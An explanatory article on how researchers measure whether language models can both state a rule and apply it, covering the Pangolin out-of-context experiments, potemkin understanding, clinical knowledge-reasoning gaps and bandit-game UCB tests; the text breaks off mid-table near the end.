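# Measuring whether a language model knows a rule or uses it

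## Stating a rule, applying it, and the four possible results

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models with extra training for conversation. Companies and users often give these models rules, such as a refund policy, a house style, or a list of topics to avoid. A rule here is a general statement that determines the right output for many inputs. A model can often state a rule and still produce outputs that break it, and it can also produce outputs that fit a rule it cannot state.

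In 1949, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. Developmental psychologists have observed this split in young children. *Structure and Implementation of Novel Task Rules* describes an experiment in which three-year-olds kept doing the task they had started with after an adult told them to switch to another. When the adult asked what the rules were, the children recalled them accurately.

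### The Pangolin example

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) further trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on descriptions of invented chatbots. One description was, in effect, "Pangolin answers in German." They then asked the model how Pangolin would reply to ordinary English questions, without mentioning German in the prompt.

The restating question "What does Pangolin do?" asks the model to say what the rule is. "How would Pangolin reply to: What's the weather like today?" is an application question. It doesn't mention the rule, but the model must act on the rule to answer correctly. A language detector checked only whether the reply was in German, so the quality of the weather report did not count. The models were better at recalling the descriptions than at acting on them.

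Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts. After fine-tuning, the Pangolin rule is out of context, meaning that the model learned it in training and it doesn't appear in the text the model reads when it answers. If the prompt had begun "You are Pangolin and you answer in German", the rule would have been in context, and the test would have measured ordinary instruction-following.

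A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. It complicates the measurement because the model's own words become part of its input. If the model first writes "Pangolin is the German-speaking one", the rule is already in context when it produces the answer.

Building on this point, Evans (2026), in the short primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion through non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in the context window, the text the model has in front of it. For example, he asks who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately replies "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts internally. A model that first writes "Taylor Swift was born in 1989" has done the same reasoning in context. Evans uses "out of context" to describe where the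 reasoning steps are, but when the term is applied to a rule, it describes where the rule is. He notes that other definitions exist, and that the 2023 experiments used weaker models but remain useful for their designs.

A score means little without the chance level, which is the score that random guessing would earn. The chance level is 50% for a yes/no question with balanced answers and close to zero for an English question that calls for a German reply.

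### Four results for one rule

With one restating question and one application question, a single rule can come out in four ways.

| Result | "What does Pangolin do?" | The weather question | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and applies | "It answers in German" | German reply | The model uses the rule, or gets the right output by another route |
| States only | "It answers in German" | English reply | The model fails to retrieve the rule, to see that it is relevant, or to carry it out |
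| Applies only | Wrong or no answer | German reply | The model has a habit it cannot describe, or the German has some other cause |
| Neither | Wrong or no answer | English reply | The model lacks the rule, or the questions fail to draw it out |

Even the best result should be interpreted with some caution. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, gave the open model Qwen3-32B a written procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked it to show every step. On five-digit numbers, it got 90 of 100 sums right, but its steps followed the procedure in only 24 of those 90. For the other 66, the written work gives no sign that the model used the rule.

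"States only" is the result that has attracted the most attention, and it covers at least three different failures. The model may not recall the sentence about Pangolin when asked about the weather. It may recall the sentence but treat the prompt as an ordinary weather question. Or it may try to answer in German but be unable to write it. Another invented chatbot, Aardvark, replies to the name of a country with its international calling code. Berglund and colleagues point out that a model can fail to answer as Aardvark because it never worked out the task or because it does not know the code for Zimbabwe.

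Experimenters can separate these failures by putting the needed information in the prompt, which rules out a failure to retrieve it. In *We Are What We Remember*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with chatbot characters that have to remember earlier conversations, so the information came from stored memory rather than training. With the right memories in the prompt, the model answered 96.67% of direct questions about them, but the memory shaped its reply in only 50.65% of the situations that called for it, a shortfall that retrieval cannot explain. They also audited 100 failed replies from their own memory system, which has to find the memories itself. In 36, the needed memory never reached the prompt, and in the other 64 it did but the reply didn't use it properly. They chose the 100 by quota from different kinds of situation, so the split is at best a rough guide to how common each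 failure is.

The clearest measurements of failures to carry out a rule come from Barman and colleagues. They asked Qwen3-32B to write a general formula for each of 214 school word problems, then apply that formula to a matching problem with new quantities. It wrote 191 correct formulas and applied 181 of them correctly. When the new quantities were much harder to calculate with, it applied only 90 of the same 191 correctly. The formulas had not changed, and the prompt included an instruction to use them, so the extra failures came from the calculation.

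In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on new facts recalled them almost perfectly but used them poorly in chained questions, apparently because the network stores the facts where its later reasoning steps do not access them.

The mix of causes is probably shifting as models improve. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), a study of AI agents in Minecraft, found that the best models' difficulty with applying knowledge is shrinking fast. Working out which knowledge they need now makes up a larger share of their remaining difficulty.

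Grammar provides an example of "applies only", since human speakers also follow grammatical rules they cannot state. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares two measures of a model's grammar. One uses the probabilities the model assigns to sentences, and the other uses the judgments it gives when prompted. The difference, which the study calls the inarticulate gap, is positive when the model's probabilities reflect a distinction that its answers miss. But the gap also appears in base models, which are not trained for conversation and handle direct questions badly. In Google's Gemma 3 base models, it fell from 0.473 at the smallest size to 0.070 at the largest for the languages with the most training text. Some of what looks like an inability to state a known rule is therefore difficulty answering direct questions.

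A "neither" result is weak evidence that a model lacks the rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows the linguists' distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion, and warns that failing a single test does not prove a capacity missing. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) gives an example using probes, which read information out of a model's internal activity. On one kind of analogy, probes found information in open models that the same models failed to use when prompted. With ordinary prompting, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus scored 0.90 and 0.91, about level with the probes, so the shortfall came from the weaker models rather than the task.

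### Why two averages are not enough

Experiments usually cover many rules and often report two averages, the share of rules restated and the share applied. If a model restates 80 of 100 rules and applies 60, the number it both restates and applies could be anywhere from 40 to 60.

If a model restates 80 of 100 rules and applies 60, it both restates and applies between 40 and 60 of them. The overlap can't exceed 60 because the model applied only 60 rules. It can't be less than 40 because at most 20 of the rules it applied are ones it failed to restate. In general, with *n* rules of which the model restates *r* and applies *a*, the overlap lies between max(0, *r* + *a* − *n*) and min(*r*, *a*).

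The figure of interest is the conditional application rate, the share of application questions the model gets right about rules it restated correctly. Here it could be anywhere from 40/80 to 60/80 (50% to 75%).

| | Largest overlap | Restating and applying unrelated | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and applies | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| States only | 20 | 32 | 40 |
| Applies only | 0 | 12 | 20 |
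| Neither | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Conditional application rate | 75% | 60% | 50% |

The averages are 80% and 60% in every column. The 20-point difference between them equals the "states only" cases minus the "applies only" cases, so the two kinds of mismatch offset each other.

If a model states the rule without applying it as often as it applies the rule without stating it, the two kinds of mismatch cancel in the totals. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), a small study of models choosing strategies in a simulated market, GPT-5-mini described the correct strategy in 25.9% of cases under one condition and carried out the correct strategy in 25.9%. The text treats the gap between describing and acting as closed, but the results table lists a gap of 14.8% for the same condition. These percentages and the table's other columns are consistent with 27 cases, in which the model described the correct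 strategy 7 times and carried it out 7 times, but did both in only 3 cases. The 14.8% would then be the 4 cases where the model described the strategy correctly and did something else.

Jia and colleagues state that a difference between two averages is not the fraction of items known but unused, and the two measures diverge in their results. Of the three existing memory systems they tested, SimpleMem had the smallest gap, at 35.9 points, but also the lowest conditional rate, at 30.0%. The setup with the right memories already in the prompt had the largest gap, at 41.0 points, with a conditional rate of 55.6%. Its recall was almost perfect, and high recall widens the gap, so a system can narrow its gap by recalling less.

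The conditional rate also has a weakness. It scores each model only on the rules that model restated, so a model that restates only the easy ones gets an easier test. Jia and colleagues therefore also compared four memory systems on the 36 items for which all four had answered every direct question correctly. Their own system still led by 19.4 points, though 36 items is a small sample.

### A formal definition of "knows"

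So far "knows" has meant little more than "gives the right answer to a restating question". In an appendix, Berglund and colleagues offer something more exact, without claiming that it is a particularly good formalization. Let *M* be a model, φ a proposition, and *M*(*x*) the model's output for input *x* when it always picks the most probable next word. Then:

*M* knows φ if and only if *M*(*x*) = "Yes" for every input *x* that means "Is φ true?"

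The definition requires the model to agree under every wording, so a model that agrees that Pangolin answers in German under one wording and denies it under another does not know the rule. According to a footnote, no real model is likely to meet a definition this strict.

Acting on knowledge is a separate condition, which belongs to their account of situational awareness (roughly, a model's awareness that it is a model and of whether it is in testing or in use):

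For every input *x*, if *M* knows that *ŷ* is the best output for *x*, then *M*(*x*) = *ŷ*.

"Best" means earning the highest reward under some description of what the model should aim for. Keeping the two conditions separate is useful because it makes "states only" a coherent possibility. But the formalism does not account for the failure to see relevance. Suppose a model says yes to every wording of "Does Pangolin answer in German?" but says no to "Is a German sentence the best reply to this weather question?" and answers in English. It knows the rule, and it does not violate the acting condition, because that condition covers only outputs the model knows to be best. The appendix acknowledges that a model will not infer every consequence of what it knows, and that the link between general knowledge and knowledge of the best output is unspecified.

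The definition also never requires the model to answer "no", so a model that says yes to everything would count as knowing every proposition and its negation. The repair suggested in the footnote is to require that a model that knows φ also knows that the negation of φ is not true.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) fine-tuned open models from four families on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. When further training replaced an answer with a new one, the models gave the new answer to an open question but often confirmed the old answer as well as the new one. GPT 5.4, a stronger model, showed a similar gap between confirming and producing. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it produced the right score half the time, but it accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a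 wrong one 88% of the time. The formal definition covers only confirming, which is a different ability from producing. A good restating test for Pangolin would therefore include the open question and also check that the model rejects "Pangolin answers in French".

### What can spoil the comparison

Restating and application questions may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the rule. "Does Pangolin answer in German?" takes one word, and a guesser gets it right half the time, while the weather question takes a whole sentence of German. In grammar tests, application is the easier side, because judging a sentence adds demands that assigning it a probability does not. One check is to put the rule in the prompt and see whether the model can then do the task. If it cannot, we learn very little from its failure without the rule in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues ran this check and found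 that smaller models did worse at the chatbots' tasks even with the description in the prompt.

A leak is wording in the prompt, or in the model's own answer, that supplies the rule the model was meant to recall. The prompt "Reply as Pangolin, the German assistant" contains an obvious leak. A leak is easier to miss when the model begins its chain of thought by reciting Pangolin's description. The test then measures recall followed by instruction-following rather than unaided use of the rule.

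Memorized wording can produce a right answer to either question. A model may complete "Pangolin answers in" with "German" as a string of words, and it can also reproduce a German reply to the exact weather prompt if its training data included both. Evans says researchers often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned or remembered, so they look for questions that are very unlikely to have appeared in training. Dai and colleagues controlled for earlier knowledge by testing their models before fine-tuning, when the models answered around 6% of the questions or fewer. The later test questions used forms absent from the training texts.

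Finally, a score can't be interpreted without a suitable baseline, a score to compare it with. Chance is the simplest baseline, but people still get it wrong. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a test made of four-choice and two-choice questions, with equal weight on each set. Guessing earns 37.5 on average, so a score of 40 is barely better than chance. Pangolin needs a stricter baseline, because fine-tuning on many texts that mention German might make a model start replying in German whichever chatbot the prompt names. A control model, given the same training on texts without the Pangolin rule, is a better comparison because it shows how often a model replies in German without having been taught the rule.

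## Defining a concept and then using it: tests on what models already know

The Pangolin experiments taught models new rules. Models also learn many rules in their original training, such as what makes a poem a haiku, and an experimenter can test those without fine-tuning. But these tests have no control model, because nobody has a copy of GPT-4o trained without text about haikus.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of whether models can use concepts they can define. In their opening example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, though it seemed to recognize this when asked about them. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a failure a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with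 nothing behind them.

### Thirty-two concepts and three ways to use them

The test covers 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. The researchers asked each of seven models to define all 32 concepts and graded the 224 definitions themselves. These requests for definitions were restating questions, and the researchers also asked three kinds of application question.

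In the classification task, the model judged whether an example was an instance of a concept that the prompt named but did not define. For literary techniques, some examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training ended, so the models could not have memorized them. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the correct answer.

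In the generation task, the model wrote a new example under constraints, such as a piece about friendship that illustrates a literary technique, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity". In the editing task, it changed an existing example so that it fitted the concept or no longer did, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

The models defined the concepts correctly in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%). Mancoridis and colleagues then measured how often each model failed the application questions for concepts it had defined correctly. This "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classification, after an adjustment for guessing, and 0.40 for both generation and editing. For generation and editing, it is one minus the conditional application rate.

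### Why 0.55 means 27.5% wrong

A model that guesses on yes/no questions gets about half of them wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore doubled the classification error rate, so that guessing scores 1 and perfect performance scores 0. A doubled rate of 0.55 means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong.

The same correction works for any number of choices. If guessing earns an accuracy of *c*, then:

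rescaled failure rate = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − *c*)

With two choices, *c* is 1/2, so dividing by it doubles the error rate. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its error rate is (1 − *k*)/2. Doubling that gives 1 − *k*, the share on which it guessed. On this reading, the models were guessing on 55% of the examples. The reading is wrong if the errors come from a misconception, because a model with a firm but wrong idea of a concept can do worse than chance and score above 1.

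Guessing almost never produces a valid sonnet, so *c* is close to zero for generation and the formula leaves the error rate as it is. The caption to the main results mentions scaling only for classification, and the breakdown by subject confirms that the generation rates are not scaled. In game theory, two of the models have a generation failure rate of 1.00 with a standard error of zero. If that rate had been doubled, half of their responses would have been correct, and the standard error could not be zero.

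Critics have objected that doubling the classification error rate inflates the results. Correcting for guessing is standard, but the doubling does make the results easy to misread. Classification looks like the hardest of the three tasks, although the models gave wrong answers less often there than in generation or editing. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. One online critic halved the figures for all three tasks to recover the plain error rates, which cut the failure rates for generation and editing from 40% to 20%, even though those had never been doubled.

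The overall averages also hide large differences between subjects. The table below gives error rates averaged over the seven models, with the doubling removed.

| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory has the fewest errors in classifying examples and the most in generating them, and the psychological biases show the reverse. If the models were only reciting definitions, we would expect them to be bad at both tasks on the same concepts.

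The tasks probably explain much of this. A generation task in game theory could require a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse). A model can understand Pareto optimality and still fail to construct that table, much as Qwen3-32B wrote correct formulas but then made mistakes with difficult quantities. Classifying the biases takes no calculation, but the right answers are matters of judgment, set by a majority of three psychologists who may have split two to one. The overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which accounted for 630 of the 791 graded edits.

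Repeating the tasks with the definition in the prompt, as Berglund and colleagues did with their chatbot descriptions, would help separate these causes.

### The keystone argument

Mancoridis and colleagues use these failures to argue more broadly that exams designed for people are not valid tests of language models. Their first premise is that an exam can test a concept with a handful of questions because people's misunderstandings are few and regular. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a single good question can expose the mistake.

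The formal version starts with the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone is a minimal set *S* of strings for which the following is true:

If *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

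A person who gets the keystone right therefore has the whole concept right. The same would be true of a model if models could misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets everything in *S* right but its interpretation differs from *f*\* elsewhere.

The logic is sound, but real exams probably don't contain keystones. The framework doesn't allow for slips. Someone who knows the 5-7-5 pattern may miscount the syllables of one poem, and that one error makes *f* differ from *f*\*. Once *F*ₕ includes people who slip, hardly any short list of questions is a keystone, even for people.

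The experiment also treats a correct definition as a keystone by itself. Critics object that students often memorize definitions they cannot use. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a keystone may need more than a definition. They give the example of a student who can state the quadratic formula. We might not say the student understands it until we have seen them apply it a few times.

They therefore simulated larger keystones, which required a correct definition plus several correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model got ten further classification questions right. The larger keystones improved the results only modestly. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

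Scores for people on the same tasks would have addressed the objection more directly, but the study reports none. It instead gives examples of mistakes that, in the researchers' judgment, people who understood the concept would not make. For the Reddit posts, the researchers could have made a rough human comparison by counting how often one psychologist disagreed with the other two. The results show that these models often failed to use concepts they could define, but not whether people who can define the same concepts would fail less often or in different ways.

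*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and three AI models wrote to explain a set of abstract grid puzzles. In rules that were correct but did not capture the intended idea, the models used noticeably fewer words about objects than in their other rules, while people showed no such drop. This gives some support to the idea that models err in different ways from people, although it concerns the wording of rules and not failures to apply them.

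### Models that grade their own answers

A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but wrong idea of it, or several conflicting ideas. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate prompt, each model judged whether its own examples were genuine. The "incoherence" score is the share of mismatches, multiplied by two as before. It averaged 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

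A mismatch shows that the model made an error somewhere, because the example and the verdict can't both be right. A match shows much less, because a model that consistently treated haikus as 5-8-5 would write incorrect haikus, approve all of them and get a perfect score of zero.

Mancoridis and colleagues also built a fully automated test. It starts with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When a model gets one right, it writes five new questions on the same concept, answers them, and grades each answer in a fresh prompt. Because a model could do well by approving everything, it also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer and grades that too. The share of unexpected grades was 31%. The researchers doubled this, as before, to get 0.62, which they describe as a lower bound on the potemkin rate.

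For the answers that the model meant to be right, there are four possibilities.

| The model's answer | The model's grade | Counted as a potemkin? | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | No | No error |
| Right | Incorrect | Yes | Grading |
| Wrong | Incorrect | Yes | Answering |
| Wrong | Correct | No | Both |

The test misses wrong answers that the model approves, which lowers its error count. It also counts right answers that the model rejects, which raises the count even though the model used the concept correctly when it answered. The count is a lower bound on wrong answers only if the model rejects right answers no more often than it approves wrong ones, and the experiment does not establish that.

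The paper's own example is a grading error. Claude wrote a question about someone at a family reunion who says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." It answered that the two people are third cousins, but did not agree with that answer when grading it. The answer is right because the brothers are the two people's great-grandfathers, so the two people share great-great-grandparents, which makes them third cousins.

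Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a grading error is also a failure of understanding, because a judge who understood the concept would have graded the answer correctly. That is reasonable if grading counts as a use of the concept. But they instructed the grading model to accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, was completely correct, so the model could reject a right answer because of a careless explanation.

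The test can also miscount potemkins when it uses deliberately wrong answers. If a model tries to insert a subtle mistake and fails, the altered answer is still right, but the test counts grading it "correct" as a potemkin.

The 0.62 is double the share of unexpected grades, so it is a lower bound only on the doubled scale. If 31% of the grades are unexpected, something went wrong in at least 31% of cases, but not necessarily in 62%.

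The two self-grading tests differ on which models are worst. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second-highest incoherence score but the lowest rate on the automated test. Of the nine models, o3-mini had the lowest incoherence score, but its rate on the automated test was 0.66, slightly above average. The two scores are therefore unlikely to measure a single thing called understanding.

### Pairing each task with the knowledge it needs

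A model can define a concept and still lack a fact needed to answer a particular question that applies it. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, August 2025) addresses this by pairing each of 40 clinical reasoning tasks with questions about the specific knowledge the task requires.

In each task, a model reads a short clinical passage and a statement, then decides whether the statement follows from the passage (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In one passage, a woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease is taking a high dose of metformin. The statement is that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys.

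The paired questions each ask whether a statement is true or false. One states the relevant fact, that this dose is unsafe because severe kidney disease greatly raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid. The other falsely states that the dose is acceptable. A model that always answers "true" gets only half right, which closes the loophole in Berglund and colleagues' formal definition of knowledge.

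Jullien and colleagues tested six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and sampled ten answers per question. The models averaged 91.8% on the paired knowledge questions and 25% on the main tasks, although the detailed results for the main tasks average about 21%.

Item-by-item pairing lets us check whether a model that failed a task knew the fact behind it. Pairing matters less when models know nearly all the facts, because the two averages alone then limit the conditional application rate to a narrow range. Suppose the models knew the needed fact for 91.8% of tasks and got 25% of tasks right. By the overlap formula given earlier, they knew the fact and also got the task right in 16.8% to 25% of cases. The conditional application rate is then between 18% and 27%, so ignorance of the facts can't explain most of the failures.

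The two kinds of question still differ in difficulty. Guessing earns 50% on the knowledge questions, which offer two choices, and 33% on the main tasks, which offer three. More importantly, the knowledge question identifies the relevant fact. A model that reads that the metformin dose is unsafe because of the patient's kidneys only has to agree. In the main task, the model has to notice the kidney problem, recall what it means for metformin and work out how it bears on the statement. Confirming something is easier than producing it, as Davidson and colleagues found with invented facts.

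Some of the knowledge questions are application questions with a hint. One is whether a wound-healing result fails to prove that a drug works "because there is no comparison group". Answering it requires applying a general rule about evidence to a particular trial. The models were almost always right on questions like this, so they could apply the rule once the prompt had pointed it out. The large gap between the scores may therefore come mainly from the models failing to identify which knowledge is relevant. Adding the true knowledge statement to the main prompt would test this.

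The main scores are also below chance. Picking among the three answers at random would score 33%, so scores of 21% or 25% mean that the models favored answers the researchers had marked wrong. They did so consistently. On average, about 87% of a model's repeated answers to a task agreed with each other.

Jullien and colleagues attribute this to systematic shortcuts, such as treating any reported improvement as proof that a drug works, and their transcripts contain clear examples. But an error in the answer key may be part of the problem. A trial with no comparison group can neither prove nor disprove that a drug works. The paper's discussion therefore treats "neutral" as the correct answer, but the template for generating these tasks gives "contradiction". If the scoring followed the template, it marked models wrong for reasoning correctly.

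The metformin task raises a similar doubt. Metformin may be dangerous for this patient and still lower her blood sugar, so a careful reader could defend the answer "neutral". Average accuracy on tasks of this type was 4%.

The results for Llama 3.2 3B, by far the weakest model in the group, are also odd. It had the lowest average score on the knowledge questions but the highest score on judging clinical risk, with 27% when it reasoned step by step and 25% when it did not. Those scores are close to chance, while o3 scored zero on the same tasks. A weak model that partly guesses can beat a strong one if the strong one consistently gives an answer that is wrong according to the key, either because strong models share an error or because the key is faulty.

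The study is also small, with ten tasks for each of four types of reasoning, and Jullien and colleagues call their conclusions indicative. It gives good evidence that models can confirm medical facts without applying them to a case, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

### What is known about newer models

Both studies used old models. The seven in the main potemkin test all date from 2024 or early 2025, and no rerun on 2026 models appears to have been published, so the test's failure rates can't be taken as estimates for current systems. Two studies from 2026 examine related abilities in newer models.

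*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether an item belongs to a set of acceptable answers with how well they list the set. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging on the simplest type of problem. Their listing scores were lower, by 0.26 for GPT-5.1 and 0.08 for Opus. On numerical problems, Opus had the larger gap, at 0.14 compared with 0.04 for GPT-5.1. Both models had a large gap on code.

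So stronger models can still be better at one of recognizing and producing than the other, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the material, as it did in the potemkin test. Switching off reasoning probably matters too, since a model that can check a list as it writes may catch what it left out.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) comes closer to separating stating a rule from using it. Models had to work out the rules of an invented physical world, rewrite them in a form they could use, and make predictions. Out of five attempts each, Claude Opus 4.7 passed three, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one.

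Only Claude's two failures resemble a potemkin, because it stated the rules correctly and then dropped or distorted one while rewriting them. GPT-5.5 got the content right every time, but in three attempts its set of rules was bloated or badly connected. Gemini usually failed at the start, by getting the rules wrong. Five attempts per model are too few to estimate reliably how often each problem occurs, but they show that an overall pass rate can combine failures with different causes.

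### Requiring the right answer every time

Most of the potemkin generation tasks gave each model one attempt per concept. Without repeated attempts, we can't tell whether a model that failed can never do the task or usually can and failed only that time.

Suppose two models each answer 75% of questions correctly. One always gets the same three quarters of the questions right, while the other has a 75% chance on every question. If we require four correct answers out of four attempts on each question, the first model still scores 75%, but the second falls to 0.75⁴, or about 32%. In general, if each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the probability of getting all *k* attempts right is *p*ᵏ. Real errors tend to cluster on particular questions, so scores usually fall more slowly than this formula predicts.

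Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the drop in current models. Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Some families directly test rule-following, including 8 that require manipulating symbols strictly by rule and 13 that require obeying restrictions on the answer.

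The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and they solved every family of questions at least once. On average, they solved 85.8% of families consistently across repeated attempts and variants, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the share of families solved consistently was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points lower than the share solved at least once.

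Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five recent models had already failed in four attempts, so these figures are not everyday error rates. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a model that misreads a picture hasn't necessarily failed to apply a rule. Still, the results show that a strong model can have an ability and use it unreliably, which a single attempt per question would mostly hide.

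If a test requires a model to apply a rule correctly on every attempt but to state it only once, the stricter standard alone can make the model seem worse at applying the rule than at stating it. A fair comparison gives both kinds of question the same number of attempts and varies the wording of both.

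## When the rule is in front of the model: bandit games and rule collections

In most of the tests so far, a model that broke a rule might have failed to recall it. Putting the rule in the prompt removes that explanation. The model can then go wrong only by selecting the wrong rule for the case or by failing to carry out the right one. The score is also a useful baseline for the model's score when it learned the same rule in training.

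*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that refunds items within seven days, does not refund opened items, but still refunds defective ones. Suppose a customer opens a kettle, finds that it leaks and returns it on day six. A model that refuses the refund because the box is open has selected the wrong rule, since the exception for defects applies. A model that cites the exception but refuses because it miscounts the days has selected the right rules but applied them incorrectly. The refusal alone doesn't show which mistake occurred.

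### The bandit game

A multi-armed bandit is a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among several buttons. Each button gives a random reward that varies around a fixed average the player doesn't know. Always pressing the button that has done best so far may keep the player from discovering a better one, but continuing to try every button wastes presses on bad ones.

The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule handles this trade-off with a formula. In a common version, the player computes a value for each button:

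UCB value = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number of presses of that button. The player then presses the button with the highest value. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for a button with few presses and infinite for a button with none. Here is an example after ten presses:

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value |
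|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Blue | 3 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Green | 1 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 2.25 |
| Yellow | 0 | None yet | Infinite | Infinite |

The rule picks yellow, which the player has never tried. Without yellow, the rule would pick green, even though green has the lowest average.

### Right values, wrong button

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used this game to compare what a model works out with what it does. They told Gemma2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to write down the UCB algorithm, compute the value of every button and choose accordingly. The model played 64 games of 50 presses each. The prompt named the rule but didn't give the formula, so the model had to recall it from training. Once the model wrote the formula out, the rule was in context for the next choice.

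To score "knowing", the researchers extracted the UCB values from the model's written reasoning and compared them with the true values. They counted the reasoning as correct if the same button had the highest value in both sets, even if the arithmetic was wrong. To score "doing", they called a press optimal if the button had the highest UCB value of all, greedy if it had the highest among the buttons already tried, and "other" if neither was true. A press that was both optimal and greedy counted as optimal. In the example above, yellow is optimal, green is greedy, and red is "other" despite having the best average.

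The reasoning was correct in 87% of steps according to the main text, or 89% according to the appendix. The main text reports that 58% of presses in those steps were greedy and 21% were optimal. If these are percentages of all steps, as the labeling of the results suggests, the conditional application rate is 21/87, or 24%. If they are percentages of only the steps with correct reasoning, it is 21%. Either way, the model followed its own correct calculation less than a quarter of the time.

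By these definitions, a press can be greedy only while some button remains untried. Once a player has tried every button, the best tried button is the best overall, and pressing it counts as optimal. So in every greedy press, the model passed over a button it had never pressed. These presses reflect a repeated failure on one part of the rule rather than a general inability to act on a calculation. The 3,200 steps are also far from independent, because a model that never tries yellow can repeat the same mistake for the rest of the game.

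Schmied and colleagues print one response in full. After eleven presses, the model had tried only blue and green. Its arithmetic was poor (it gave blue a value of 1.17, where its own formula gives 1.59), but it correctly gave the untried buttons infinite values. It then wrote that green had the highest value and pressed green, explaining that green's value was high enough to justify another try.

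In this response, the press agreed with the model's stated conclusion. The mistake came earlier, between the values and the conclusion, and the scoring didn't catch it because it covered only the values. A reader of the whole response could fairly call the reasoning wrong. The 87% is therefore a rate of correct calculation, and some of the gap between knowing and doing lies inside the reasoning, though one printed response can't show how much. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examines whether agents act on their stated reasoning. It uses a poker simulator because many social simulations offer no standard of correct behavior to check against.

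Other results from the bandit study suggest that the model's main difficulty was trying new buttons. When the researchers made it try every button at the start of a game, it performed nearly as well as the UCB rule. Without instructions to follow UCB, it tried only about 6.5 of 10 buttons on average. The model seems to tend to stay with familiar buttons, and naming the rule did not overcome this tendency. The researchers left tests of frontier models to later work.

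### A rerun with a weaker model

In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller open model. They used three buttons instead of the original five or more, and put the UCB formula in the prompt. They also tested PaperGuide-7B, a version of the model they had trained to draft a plan before searching scientific papers.

| Share of steps | Gemma2 27B | Qwen2.5-7B | PaperGuide-7B |
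|---|---|---|---|
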